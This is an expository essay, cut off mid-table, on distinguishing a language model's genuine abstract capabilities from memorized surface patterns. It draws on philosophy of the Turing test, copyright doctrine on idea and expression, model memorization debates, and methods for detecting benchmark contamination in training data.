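# Telling Whether a Model Learned an Abstract Capability or a Surface Pattern

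## What counts as an ability and what counts as a surface pattern

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions. People who evaluate these models want to know what a correct answer is evidence of. Suppose a model is asked "What is 27 × 14?" and correctly answers 378. It may have stored the answer because "27 × 14 = 378" appeared in the text it learned from. It may have used a rule of thumb, estimating the product as 25 × 15, which is 375, and then picking the nearest number that ends in 8, because 7 × 4 is 28. Or it may have multiplied, adding 27 × 10 to 27 × 4. All three methods give 378, but on 47 × 36 the rule of thumb (near 50 × 35, ending in 2) gives 1,752, while the correct answer is 1,692.

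An *abstract capability* is a learned procedure or principle that gives right results even when the wording, setting and details change. A *surface pattern* is a regularity in wording, format or familiar examples that gives right answers only when a new case resembles the old ones. The difference matters well beyond arithmetic. People who buy a coding model want it to write new programs. A model that refuses to help with a poisoning may have learned something about harm, or it may have learned only to refuse requests containing the word "poison".

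*Training* adjusts the numbers inside a model so that its predictions better fit the training examples. Developers start with general text and then usually *fine-tune* the model by continuing the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions with an agreed way of scoring. A *held-out item* is a test item that the developer kept out of training, and *contamination* is the presence of test items, or paraphrases of them, in the training data. A question is *out of distribution* if it differs from the training examples in some stated respect, such as using longer numbers or another language. The respect has to be stated because every new question resembles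 the training data in some ways and differs from it in others.

### Four levels

At least two intermediate cases lie between a stored line of text and a general procedure. The table assumes that the training text contained "27 × 14 = 378" and shows what each kind of learning predicts for other questions.

| What the model learned | "What is 27 × 14?" | "Fourteen boxes hold 27 pencils each. How many pencils?" | "What is 38 × 26?" | "What is 4,817 × 2,936?" |
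|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word recall | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Recall through a paraphrase | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Skill confined to one family (two-digit products) | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| A rule that transfers | Right | Right | Right | Right, apart from slips |

Real models are messier than this. One could multiply any bare pair of two-digit numbers and still stumble over the pencils.

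The nearest published scheme, in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), has three levels. Memorization reproduces a text nearly exactly and survives only small changes to it. "Comprehension" consists of learned associations that hold up under paraphrase. Reasoning is a search in which both the next move and the stopping point depend on the problem. The scheme has no separate level for a skill confined to one family of problems, but the paper describes such a skill well. A model that has seen three grade-school word problems of a certain type may have to reason through the fourth, whereas a model that has seen 10,000 may complete the next one from something like muscle memory. No test question has leaked in the second case, but the type is so familiar that the model no longer needs the ability the test was designed to measure.

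*Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a usable definition for the bottom row, the rule that transfers. Under this definition, the model extracts the essential pattern regardless of how the problem looks, then applies consistent rules to that pattern. The rules don't have to be the ones people use. As Millière and Rathkopf argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), a giant table of memorized sums would not amount to competence at addition, but a general algorithm would, even one very different from how people add.

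A score on the first column of the table cannot separate the rows, and the reason is simple arithmetic about evidence. After a right answer, the odds that the model has the rule and not mere recall become

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{rule})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{recall})}.$$

If a question appeared in the training text, a model that learned the rule and a model that only recalls answers are both almost certain to get it right. Correct answers to such questions barely change the odds that the model learned the rule, however many of them the benchmark contains. But if a model with the rule would get a question right 95 times in 100 and a model with only recall would get it right once in 100, a single right answer multiplies those odds by 95. The strength of the evidence therefore depends mostly on the choice of questions, and a leaderboard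 percentage reveals little about that choice. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point to an awkward case in which GPT-3.5, an early chat model, scored higher on two logic benchmarks when the prompt told it to avoid logical reasoning.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave an extreme example of a machine that relies on stored answers. He was criticizing the Turing test, in which a judge converses by typing and tries to tell a machine from a person. Block imagined programmers who list every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which one party's replies all make sense. They store the list on tape. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence,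 B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, and continues this way for the hour. Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can converse about anything as sensibly as its programmers could.

The example proves that, as a matter of logic, even a capacity to reply sensibly to *whatever* a judge might type does not guarantee intelligence, because intelligence depends partly on how the machine produces the replies. Block added the story of a man who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The moves he plays are brilliant, but they are not evidence of his own skill at chess.

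The example still allows an evaluator to learn something from behavior. Block considered the objection that an hour's talk allows something like 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than there are particles in the universe, and replied that he needed only a logically possible machine. That reply is fair for an argument about the concept of intelligence, but an evaluator is testing a physical system with limited storage and wants good evidence about it rather than proof.

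The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how long a machine that looks up its replies in a table could keep passing a Turing test. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, Shieber (2006) shows that a machine able to reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations has about a 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> chance of doing so in more than three quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen ones. A machine that passes therefore almost certainly covers at least half of all possible conversations, and a table with that coverage grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber then grants the machine a store of 10<sup>200</sup> bits, far more than his estimate for the entire universe. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 670, and English carries roughly one bit per character, so the table runs out after some 140 words, or less than a minute of talk.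 The calculations for a later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), also include the time that signals need to cross the store, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. With a realistic storage density and a radius of one mile, the machine lasts between five and six seconds.

The same reasoning applies to multiplication. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and their products fit into about 14 kilobytes, so even a perfect score on all of them does not rule out a lookup table. There are about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> pairs of ten-digit numbers, and no existing model could store all their products, so correct answers on a random sample would rule out a lookup table. A model also cannot recall answers that were absent from its training data, which is why evaluators search that data for test questions.

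Shieber's argument works only if the questions are drawn at random from the whole space. A typical benchmark has a few thousand questions, often public, and a large model can easily store them. Even if a model isn't a pure lookup table, it may not have learned a general rule. Block also foresaw this, and suggested a hybrid that gets around the storage problem by combining a modest number of stored conversations with a set of tricks for everything else. A language model with many partial rules, each of which works on a narrow range of cases, is much more likely than a pure lookup table, and storage limits don't rule it out.

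### Competence and performance

It is also possible to read too much into a model's failure. Cognitive scientists address this problem with the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, which is what a system knows or can compute, and *performance*, which is what it does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asked researchers to apply the distinction to machines as they already do to infants and animals. For example, babies drop their toys as if they didn't know about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They expect the unsupported object to fall, and they drop their toys because their motor control is poor.

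A language model can have an ability and still fail a test of it because of how the question is asked. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which researchers asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, and also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the explicit answers did. Instructions also matter. In one comparison, people had beaten models at sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received training and feedback and the models had received neither. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

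The amount of computation a model can do before answering may matter most. A model that can first write out intermediate steps has far more computation available than one that must answer at once. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 14.2% right on multiplication with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning, scored on the first 15 significant digits. Models can also fail by not giving a final answer. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026), about 11% of the outputs of three Qwen models on a mathematics benchmark ended without one, and ordinary scoring would count each of those as an error in mathematics.

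The risk is that "performance" becomes an excuse for every failure. Firestone gives the counterexample of Nim, a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers raised Nim among people and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Because he still failed after the researchers had removed the obstacle, the case that he lacked the competence became much stronger. Researchers can apply the same method to language models by identifying a suspected obstacle, removing it and testing again.

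This works only if the obstacle is separate from the ability, and people disagree about whether it is. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over analogies between strings of letters, in which models did worse when experimenters scrambled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Defenders answered that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly, and that counting is not part of analogy. More data alone would not settle this, because someone has to decide what "analogy" is supposed to include.

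### The range has to come first

Whether a rule counts as a surface pattern depends on which cases it is meant to cover. Jiang and Zhai's test is an example. They give a model a shuffled list of comparisons (Amy is in front of Bob, Bob is in front of Carl, and so on, for up to 1,024 names) and ask whether the person at one end stands in front of the person at the other. The proper method is to chain the comparisons together, but they acknowledge that there is a shortcut. The people at the ends each appear in only one comparison, so a model can find Amy's, see that she is in front of somebody, and answer yes. This always gives the right answer for questions about the two ends, however long the list is, but it is useless for questions about two people in the middle. The shortcut is therefore a surface pattern only if the model is also meant to handle people in the middle.

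Problem length also makes it harder to tell an ability from a surface pattern. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that leading models stayed above 50% through eight-digit multiplication, that smaller ones collapsed at four digits, and that all of them failed at 15. Failing at 15 digits doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the rule. Long multiplication of two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² single-digit products. A model that followed the right procedure but slipped on 1% of those steps would get about 96% of two-digit problems right, 53% at eight digits and 10% at 15. This illustration doesn't prove that the models work this way, but it fits the leading models' figures about as well as the explanation that they never learned to multiply. People with pencil and paper also fail at some length. A steady decline with the number of steps suggests a general procedure carried out unreliably,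 whereas a sudden drop exactly where the training examples stop suggests a skill confined to one family of problems.

Looking for the mechanism doesn't guarantee a yes-or-no answer either. Millière and Rathkopf note that small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) can contain both a general algorithm and memorized answers, which can interfere with the algorithm.

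In training experiments, too, whether a model appears to have learned to order things depends on the range of questions tested. Jiang and Zhai fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on ordering questions that used other relations and held out "in front of" and "behind". It reached 100% on the relations it had trained on but stayed near 55% on the held-out pair, where guessing gives 50% and the untrained model scored 55.6%. Reinforcement learning raised the held-out score to 81.2% in the better of two runs, so some of what the model learned carried over to new words. Yet on the longest lists, the model's answers to two equivalent wordings agreed no better than chance. The two methods used different data and budgets, so these results are not a fair comparison between them.

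An evaluator can avoid this confusion by stating the claim before testing: which cases it covers, in what wordings, up to what size, with which tools and how much room to reason, and how often the model must be right. Success then supports the claim over the range that the test sampled. The strongest model Jiang and Zhai tested, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, got 99.9% right on lists of up to 1,024 names. At 2,048 names it got 94% right in the original wording and 65% in an equivalent one, though the layout of the questions had also changed, so length may not be the only cause. It matters that the range is set first, because someone who has already seen the results can nearly always find one range over which the model looks competent and another over which it does not.

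## How copyright courts separate an idea from its expression

Copyright courts have faced a similar problem for much longer than evaluators have. When two works resemble each other, a judge or jury must decide why. The later author may have copied the earlier work's *expression*, meaning its particular words, scenes, characters or arrangement, which copyright protects. The author may have taken only an *idea*, such as a method, a fact or a type of plot, which anyone may use. Or the author may never have seen the earlier work. An evaluator who sees a right answer must similarly decide whether the model copied a text or learned a method, although judges must also decide who owns what.

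### The book and the system

In 1859 Charles Selden copyrighted a book that explained a new system of bookkeeping. The system showed a day's, week's or month's accounts on a single page or two facing pages, and the book included sample forms with ruled lines and headings. Baker then sold account books that worked in much the same way, but with differently arranged columns and other headings. Selden's side argued that nobody could use the system without forms much like his, so anyone who made such forms infringed the book's copyright.

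The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Baker v. Selden* (1879), drew the opposite conclusion. It held that if nobody can use the system without such forms, they are "necessary incidents to the art", and the public may use them along with the system. Justice Bradley compared Selden to a doctor who publishes the recipe for a medicine. The doctor owns the copyright in the book but would need a patent for the exclusive right to make the medicine, and a patent requires an official examination of whether the invention is new. Selden's copyright still covered his explanation. Anyone could use his ruled lines in a ledger, but a rival who copied his wording or diagrams, including those lines, into another textbook would have infringed it.

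### How general is too general

A play has no practical use that a court could separate from its text, so *Baker* offers little help with a borrowed plot. The best-known attempt at that problem is *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The playwright behind the hit *Abie's Irish Rose* had sued over a silent film, *The Cohens and the Kellys*, so a search for matching sentences would have been useless. Litman (2015) points out in *Silent Similarity* that the main difficulty in most early cases of this kind was how a work made entirely of pictures could infringe one made entirely of words.

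Judge Learned Hand observed that any play can be described in increasingly general terms by leaving out more and more of its events. At some point, the description covers only the play's ideas. For *Abie's Irish Rose*, the series of descriptions might run as follows.

| Description of the play | Does it fit the film? |
|---|---|
| The dialogue, line by line | No |
| A Jewish merchant's son secretly marries an Irish Catholic, passes her off as Jewish, and marries her twice more; the fathers make peace over twins at Christmas | No |
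| Two religious zealots oppose their children's marriage, and love of their grandchildren reconciles them | No |
| A Jewish and an Irish father quarrel, their children marry and have children, and the fathers are reconciled | Yes |
| Two families quarrel and make up | Yes |

In the film, religion plays no part in the feud. The Jewish father believes he has inherited a fortune, learns that it belongs to his Irish enemy, and goes to hand it over. His honesty and the Irishman's generosity end the feud. The two works therefore match only at the fourth row, and Hand held that nobody could own a plot that general, any more than the outline of *Romeo and Juliet*.

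Hand rejected the playwright's chart, which matched the characters by emotions such as love and anger, for a similar reason. The father in the play dotes on his son, while the father in the film shows his daughter affection only once. The word "love" fits both because it leaves out nearly everything about them. Any two works match if the description is vague enough, so a match means little until someone states the level of description. Hand thought nobody could ever fix the boundary between idea and expression in general, but that this case was plainly on one side of it.

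### Abstraction, filtration, comparison

The Second Circuit's *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992) turned Hand's series into a procedure for software. Computer Associates sold a scheduling program for IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, translated the program's requests for whichever operating system the machine ran. The programmer Claude Arney left for a rival, Altai, and took the ADAPTER code with him in breach of his contract. He secretly used that code for about 30% of OSCAR, a similar component at Altai. After Computer Associates sued, Altai had eight other programmers rewrite OSCAR over about six months. Altai accepted liability for the old version, so the appeal concerned the new one. The new version contained almost none of ADAPTER's code, but Computer Associates argued that it still had ADAPTER's structure.

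An earlier court had treated a program's overall purpose as its single idea and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. In that case the idea was the efficient management of a dental laboratory, which meant the first company could own a great deal of the program. The Second Circuit objected that a program consists of many subroutines, each with its own idea, and recommended three steps instead.

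The court begins with *abstraction*, describing the plaintiff's program at successive levels from the code up to its general purpose. The trial judge in *Altai* had used five levels: object code (the ones and zeros the machine runs), source code (what programmers write), parameter lists (the information that passes between subroutines), the services the program requests from the operating system, and the general outline.

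*Filtration* then removes whatever copyright does not protect at each level. This includes elements taken from the public domain and elements dictated by efficiency or by outside constraints, such as hardware, compatibility with other programs, or standard industry practice.

The rule about efficiency comes from a doctrine called *merger*. If an idea can be expressed in essentially only one way, protecting that expression would also give its author ownership of the idea. One appeals court refused to protect the written rules of a sweepstakes because it could not separate them from the sweepstakes itself. The rule about outside constraints resembles the doctrine of *scènes à faire*, or stock elements. In a suit over works about the Hindenburg airship disaster, both sides' works had scenes with German beer halls, "Heil Hitler" greetings and certain German songs. The court did not count these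 as evidence of infringement, because almost anyone writing about Nazi Germany would include them.

The opinion also gives a reason for filtration unrelated to ownership. All programmers aim for efficiency, so people who work separately will often arrive at the same efficient design. A shared design of this kind may therefore be as good evidence of independent work as of copying. In the odds formula for rules and recall, the ratio would be near 1. For example, a model that writes 270 + 108 when solving 27 × 14 would match many textbooks whether it had recalled the steps or actually multiplied.

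In the last step, *comparison*, the court asks whether the defendant took any of the expression that remains, and how important that part is to the plaintiff's program. In *Altai* very little remained, and the court held that the new OSCAR did not infringe. Virtually no lines of code were identical. Most of the similar parameter lists and macros (single instructions that set off a series of operations) were in the public domain or followed from what the program had to do, and the few others were too minor to matter. The operating system and the programs that used the component determined the list of services. The organization charts were alike, but would have been obvious to anyone who knew how the programs worked.

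The trial judge had filtered Altai's program, but the Second Circuit told future courts to filter the plaintiff's. One reason was that a court starting from the later program could miss the importance of a part that is small in that program but vital to the earlier one. The judges also sent a trade-secret claim back to the trial court, since a program with no protected expression may still contain a competitor's secret methods.

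### Proving that someone copied

A plaintiff must also prove that the defendant copied at all. In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), Ira Arnstein claimed that Cole Porter had copied his compositions in "Night and Day", "Don't Fence Me In" and other songs. Judge Jerome Frank distinguished between *copying*, which concerns where the later work came from, and *improper appropriation*, which concerns whether the defendant took too much of what the law protects. Charles Cronin has published the opinion with recordings of the disputed songs.

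Defendants seldom admit to copying, so plaintiffs usually prove it by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar. If the works have nothing in common, no amount of access proves copying. If there is evidence of access, a moderate similarity may be enough. Without that evidence, the similarity must be striking enough to rule out independent work. One of Arnstein's pieces had sold more than a million copies, so a jury could infer that Porter had heard it, and Frank sent the case to trial. Cronin finds that the songs share little beyond a few scattered notes.

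These rules roughly follow the same odds formula: access raises the starting odds of copying, and similarity multiplies them. If the starting odds are 1 to 1,000, raising them to 100 to 1 takes a resemblance that is 100,000 times as likely under copying as under independent work. Even an exact match can be weak evidence if it would often happen by chance. In the Second Circuit's *Heim v. Universal Pictures Co.* (1946), two songs shared a sequence of notes, but the sequence was so trite that the trial judge could attribute the match to coincidence.

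Copying can be proven without being improper. *Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (Scheffler, Tromer and Varia, 2022) discusses the case of Rural, a telephone company that planted fictitious listings in its directory to catch copiers. Four of those listings appeared in a larger directory published by Feist. The Supreme Court still ruled for Feist in 1991, because neither the names and numbers nor their alphabetical order was original to Rural.

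*Independent creation* is a complete defense to infringement, however close the resemblance. The Eighth Circuit's *Twentieth Century-Fox Film Corp. v. Dieckhaus* (1946) explains that when two people separately produce the same composition, each owns their version, and neither can sue unless the other had access and copied. A work also doesn't have to be new to be copyrighted. Hand wrote in the Second Circuit's *Sheldon et al. v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation et al* (1936) that earlier works anticipating a play didn't matter if the playwrights had not used them.

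A company can prepare evidence of independent creation through *clean-room* development, in which people who have never seen the original write the new version from a description of what it must do. Altai's rewrite followed much of this method. The company locked away Arney's copy of the ADAPTER code, kept him out of the project and gave the eight programmers a description of the operating-system services. But it also kept as much of the old OSCAR as it legitimately could, including the basic plan of a separate translating component, which Arney had suggested because he knew ADAPTER. The courts assumed that Altai had access to ADAPTER and decided the case on similarity, without relying on the clean room.

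People can also copy without knowing it. In *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1976), heard in the Southern District of New York, the owner of the 1963 hit "He's So Fine" sued George Harrison over "My Sweet Lord". CasebriefsCo, a publisher of case summaries, describes the older tune as four repetitions of one short phrase followed by four of another. Neither phrase was new, but the overall pattern was highly unusual, and one repetition contained an extra grace note. Judge Owen recalled in a later opinion from the same court, *ABKCO Music, Inc. v. Harrisongs Music*, that he had found Harrison to have "subconsciously plagiarized" the song. In *ABKCO Music v. Harrisongs Music*, an appeal in the dispute over money, the appeals court explained that this finding was based on substantial similarity and access. A composer's sincere account of where a melody came from is therefore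 weak evidence of its origin.

The case also shows the danger of filtering too finely. A court that removed each familiar phrase separately would have had no melody left to compare. Scheffler and colleagues quote a later opinion in which the Second Circuit raised the same concern about painting, where every color has been used before. Courts deal with this by protecting an original arrangement of unoriginal parts.

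### Inconsistent tests and a proposed measure

Legal scholars have long complained that courts judge similarity inconsistently. According to Scheffler and colleagues, the law professor Pamela Samuelson objects that courts have many tests and little guidance about which to use. Some follow *Arnstein* and others follow *Altai*. The Ninth Circuit has a two-part test that originally compared ideas and then expression, but later judges took the two parts to mean objective and subjective similarity. Mark Lemley, also a law professor, argues that the court in *Arnstein* relied on experts and ordinary listeners for the wrong questions. Frank allowed expert witnesses on whether Porter had copied but left improper appropriation to ordinary listeners. Lemley thinks ordinary people can recognize copying, but an expert may be needed to tell how much of the copied material the law protects. Judge Clark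 had made much the same objection in his dissent in *Arnstein*.

Hand answered in *Nichols* that courts still have to draw a line that seems arbitrary, since they draw such lines in nearly every kind of case. In *Altai*, the Second Circuit partly defended using different tests for different kinds of work. It let judges use experts for software, which most people cannot read, and kept the ordinary listener or reader as the standard for music and literature. It also admitted that the limits of protection for program structure were unclear and left them to later cases. These replies explain why judges need discretion, but they don't show that two courts with the same facts would reach the same result.

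Scheffler and colleagues try to make the comparison step more predictable by measuring it. Let *x* be the original, *y* the later work and *b* the background, which contains the unprotected elements of both works and any other relevant material. Their measure, called *derivation similarity*, is

$$D(x,y) = K(y \mid b) - K(y \mid b, x).$$

Each computer program that produces *y* from the material after the bar has a score in bits, which is its length plus the logarithm of the number of steps it runs. *K* is the lowest such score. *D* is therefore the number of bits that the original's protected elements save someone producing the later work. The subtraction resembles counterfactual memorization, the difference in performance on an item between models trained with it and without it.

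Suppose a later pamphlet has 1,000 words, 600 of them taken from an earlier one, and each word takes 12 bits to write out. A program that produces the later pamphlet without access to the earlier one needs 12,000 bits for the words, perhaps 200 for its instructions and 20 for running time, or 12,220 in all. With access, the program needs only 4,800 bits for the 400 new words. Its instructions grow to 240 bits because they must specify where the borrowed passage starts and ends. With the same 20 bits for running time, the total is 5,060, which is 7,160 fewer.

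Now suppose that the 600 words are a passage from the Constitution that both pamphlets quote. The passage belongs to the background, so both programs can copy it from there instead of spelling it out. Each program takes 5,060 bits, and the difference drops to zero even though the pamphlets are as alike as before.

The measure also handles merger without a special rule. If there are only eight sensible ways to word a contest rule, a program can list them all and pick one with three bits, so copying the wording saves very few bits. A program can't avoid using more bits by finding the text through brute force, because the measure also counts running time, and trying 2<sup>40</sup> possibilities adds about 40 bits.

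Nobody can compute *K* exactly in general, so the paper proposes that each side submit the simplest program it can find. The two sides must also agree on the background first, so lawyers and judges still have to do the hardest step, filtration. The paper reports that its measure agrees with the courts in every case it examines, but this is limited evidence for the measure. For *Altai*, the paper takes the background from the court's own findings and then assumes that the two programs would be about equally complex. All six cases it works through ended in the defendant's favor, so they don't show that the measure would detect an infringement.

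### Measuring how generic an element is

Generative models might also help with filtration. *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues, 2024) proposes using them to measure how generic an element is. Models tend to reproduce what was common in their training data, so an element that a model readily supplies is probably stock, and one that it rarely supplies is more likely to be original. When the researchers removed the dog from a photograph of a dog on a bench, the image model Stable Diffusion filled the gap with an empty bench. When they covered the apple in front of the man's face in Magritte's *The Son of Man*, it produced men's faces rather than apples.

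They also gave GPT-2, an early language model, idioms with the last word missing. It completed "put words in someone's" with "mouth" at a probability of 0.74. After "play it by", however, the most probable word was "yourself", at 0.37, rather than "ear". "Play it by ear" is just as much a stock phrase, so the second result shows a weakness in the method. A low probability may mean only that several continuations are plausible.

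High probability is also ambiguous, because a model would assign it to a famous poem that appears thousands of times in the training data, making the poem look generic though it may be highly original. Hacohen and colleagues recognize part of this problem and suggest that developers remove duplicates and unlawful copies first. They offer no formula for a genericity score, and they demonstrate their approach on old models but don't test it against court decisions.

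### Does a model contain what it can recite?

The same doctrines now apply to language models. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The newspaper had given ChatGPT the openings of its articles and received long, nearly exact continuations. OpenAI replied that people did not normally use the product this way. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that one could also sue a toothpick company, since anyone who measures a toothpick precisely enough can translate its length into the text of any article.

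Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, think this view misdescribes the technology. Under their definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct a nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. Because training puts the text in the model and a prompt only brings it out, they conclude that the model itself is a "copy" under copyright law. They take no position on who should win the lawsuits, and stress that much of what models learn is generalization rather than memorization.

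*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) accepts that models hold information about their training data but denies that extracting text from a model proves the model is a copy. Ordinary software can open a PDF without knowing what is in it. If the PDF is encrypted and nobody has the key, it contains the same information, but the paper argues that it isn't a copy in the relevant sense. Extracting text from a model differs from both cases because the person doing it often uses prior knowledge of the text. In one experiment, researchers recovered passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting a model with other passages from the book.

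Courts have disagreed as well. Haviv and colleagues report that in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court adopted the view that a model can be a copy of its training data. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the photo agency got Stable Diffusion to reproduce its trademark with prompts that imitated the exact grammar and structure of real Getty captions. The court acknowledged that relying on such outside information was a limitation.

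We can estimate how much information an extraction prompt supplies. Suppose a model receives 50 words of a novel and continues with the next 50 exactly, and a good predictor that had never seen the novel would need 300 more bits to get those words right. If the researcher tried about a million prompts and reported only the best, the choice of prompt could account for about 20 bits, because 2<sup>20</sup> is roughly a million. The other 280 must have come from the model. With the toothpick, all 300 come from the person who decides how to measure it. A prompt that already paraphrases the missing passage falls between these two cases, and a success with it proves much less about the model.

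So the objection about prompts is strong against the toothpick but fairly weak against a long, exact continuation of a short opening. Counting bits cannot settle whether a model that stores a text in this way is legally a copy. Failed extraction is also weak evidence that a model has not stored a text, since Haviv and colleagues note that such attacks give only a lower bound on what is stored.

A model can also reproduce protected expression without copying any training example exactly. Haviv and colleagues show generated pictures that are recognizably Super Mario although, to their knowledge, none of them was in the training data. A search for identical images would miss them, just as a search for identical sentences would have missed a plot copied into a silent film. Haviv and colleagues ask researchers who report an extraction to state what information about the original the prompt contained,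 and to check whether the similarity persists across different prompts and would have arisen without access to the original.

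## Searching training data for test questions and their paraphrases

Evaluators can search a model's training data for a test question to find out whether the model could have recalled the answer. Searching for identical wording takes the least computing. Searching by meaning also finds paraphrases, but it takes far more computing. If the developer keeps the data secret, evaluators can only infer its contents from the model's behavior.

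### Matching runs of words

An *n-gram* is a run of *n* consecutive words. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for 13-grams that appeared in both the training text and a test, and most developers still use some version of this method. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) compares the filters disclosed in nine model releases. The n-grams range from 10 words for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. Only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a search by meaning, and it doesn't explain the method.

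Word matching takes little enough computation to run on very large collections. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) checks 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks against samples of up to a million documents from each of four training collections. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the items matched. Removing the matches barely changed the results, so the paper treats contamination as ruled out. That conclusion is reasonable for copied wording, but a search for 13-word matches can't find a question that someone has rewritten.

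One of the exercises in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, shows why. It asks for a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, [3]]] becomes [1, 2, 3]. This is the benchmark's solution, with comments added:

```python
def flatten_list(list1):
    result_list = []              # the flat list to return
    if not list1: return result_list
    stack = [list(list1)]         # lists still to unpack
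    while stack:
        c_num = stack.pop()
        next = c_num.pop()        # take the last element
        if c_num: stack.append(c_num)
        if isinstance(next, list):    # a list inside the list
            if next: stack.append(list(next))
        else: result_list.append(next)
    # the elements came out backwards
    result_list.reverse()
    return result_list
```

Spiesberger and colleagues found this code in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their data:

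```python
flattened_list = []
for element in nested_list:
    if isinstance(element, list):     # flatten the inner list first
        flattened_list.extend(flatten_nested_list(element))
    else:                             # keep anything else as it is
        flattened_list.append(element)
return flattened_list
```

The first function works backwards through a stack of lists and reverses the result at the end. The second calls itself on any element that is a list. Both give the same output, and a model that had learned to write the second could answer the test question. But the two functions never share more than two words in a row.

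Spiesberger and colleagues ran the published filters on thousands of such pairs. The best one, GPT-4's search for matching 50-character strings, removed 6.5% of the duplicates of problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests, and 0.27% of the MBPP duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.57%. The filters would probably do better on raw web text, because the Olmo team had already filtered some of the easy cases out of this collection.

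### Searching by meaning

An *embedding* model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. If **a** and **b** are the lists for two texts, the usual measure of their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{|\mathbf{a}|\,|\mathbf{b}|},$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common.

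Spiesberger and colleagues computed embeddings for all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a random 1% of its earlier training text, about 260 gigabytes in total. This took two days on eight high-end processors. Items with similar embeddings aren't always duplicates, since two exercises about lists may need different solutions. For each test item, the researchers therefore took up to 100 close matches from each of five training datasets and asked Gemini 3 Flash whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item. The stronger Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the pairs Flash flagged.

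They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. They found none for MuSR, a set of murder mysteries to be solved by reasoning. The problem was worse for ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, because the reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures for duplicates lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the first judge missed some real duplicates. But false positives could also inflate the figures, because a test question counts as duplicated if just one of its hundreds of candidates is judged a match. On pairs the researchers labeled by hand, the first judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. At a rate of 5%, it would flag at least one of 100 unrelated candidates 99.4% of the time.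 The second judge should catch many of these errors, but I put more weight on the figures for the single closest match, which are about 90% for MBPP and 28% for CodeForces.

The definition of a duplicate is also broad. Among the CodeForces pairs, 15% were nearly word-for-word restatements and 10% were ordinary paraphrases, but 63% were different problems with the same algorithm. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a string of 0s and 1s, and its duplicate asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The two become the same problem if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, and a student who noticed this would get credit for understanding.

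### What training on duplicates does

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the training examples. The researchers made the semantic duplicates themselves, for instance by writing a new story around the same chain of clues. They also tested the model on a related benchmark each time. In separate runs, they trained it on the items from Olmo's data that were most similar to the test items without being duplicates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

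| Benchmark and extra training | Half with duplicates | Held-out half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** | | | *TrueDetective* |
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
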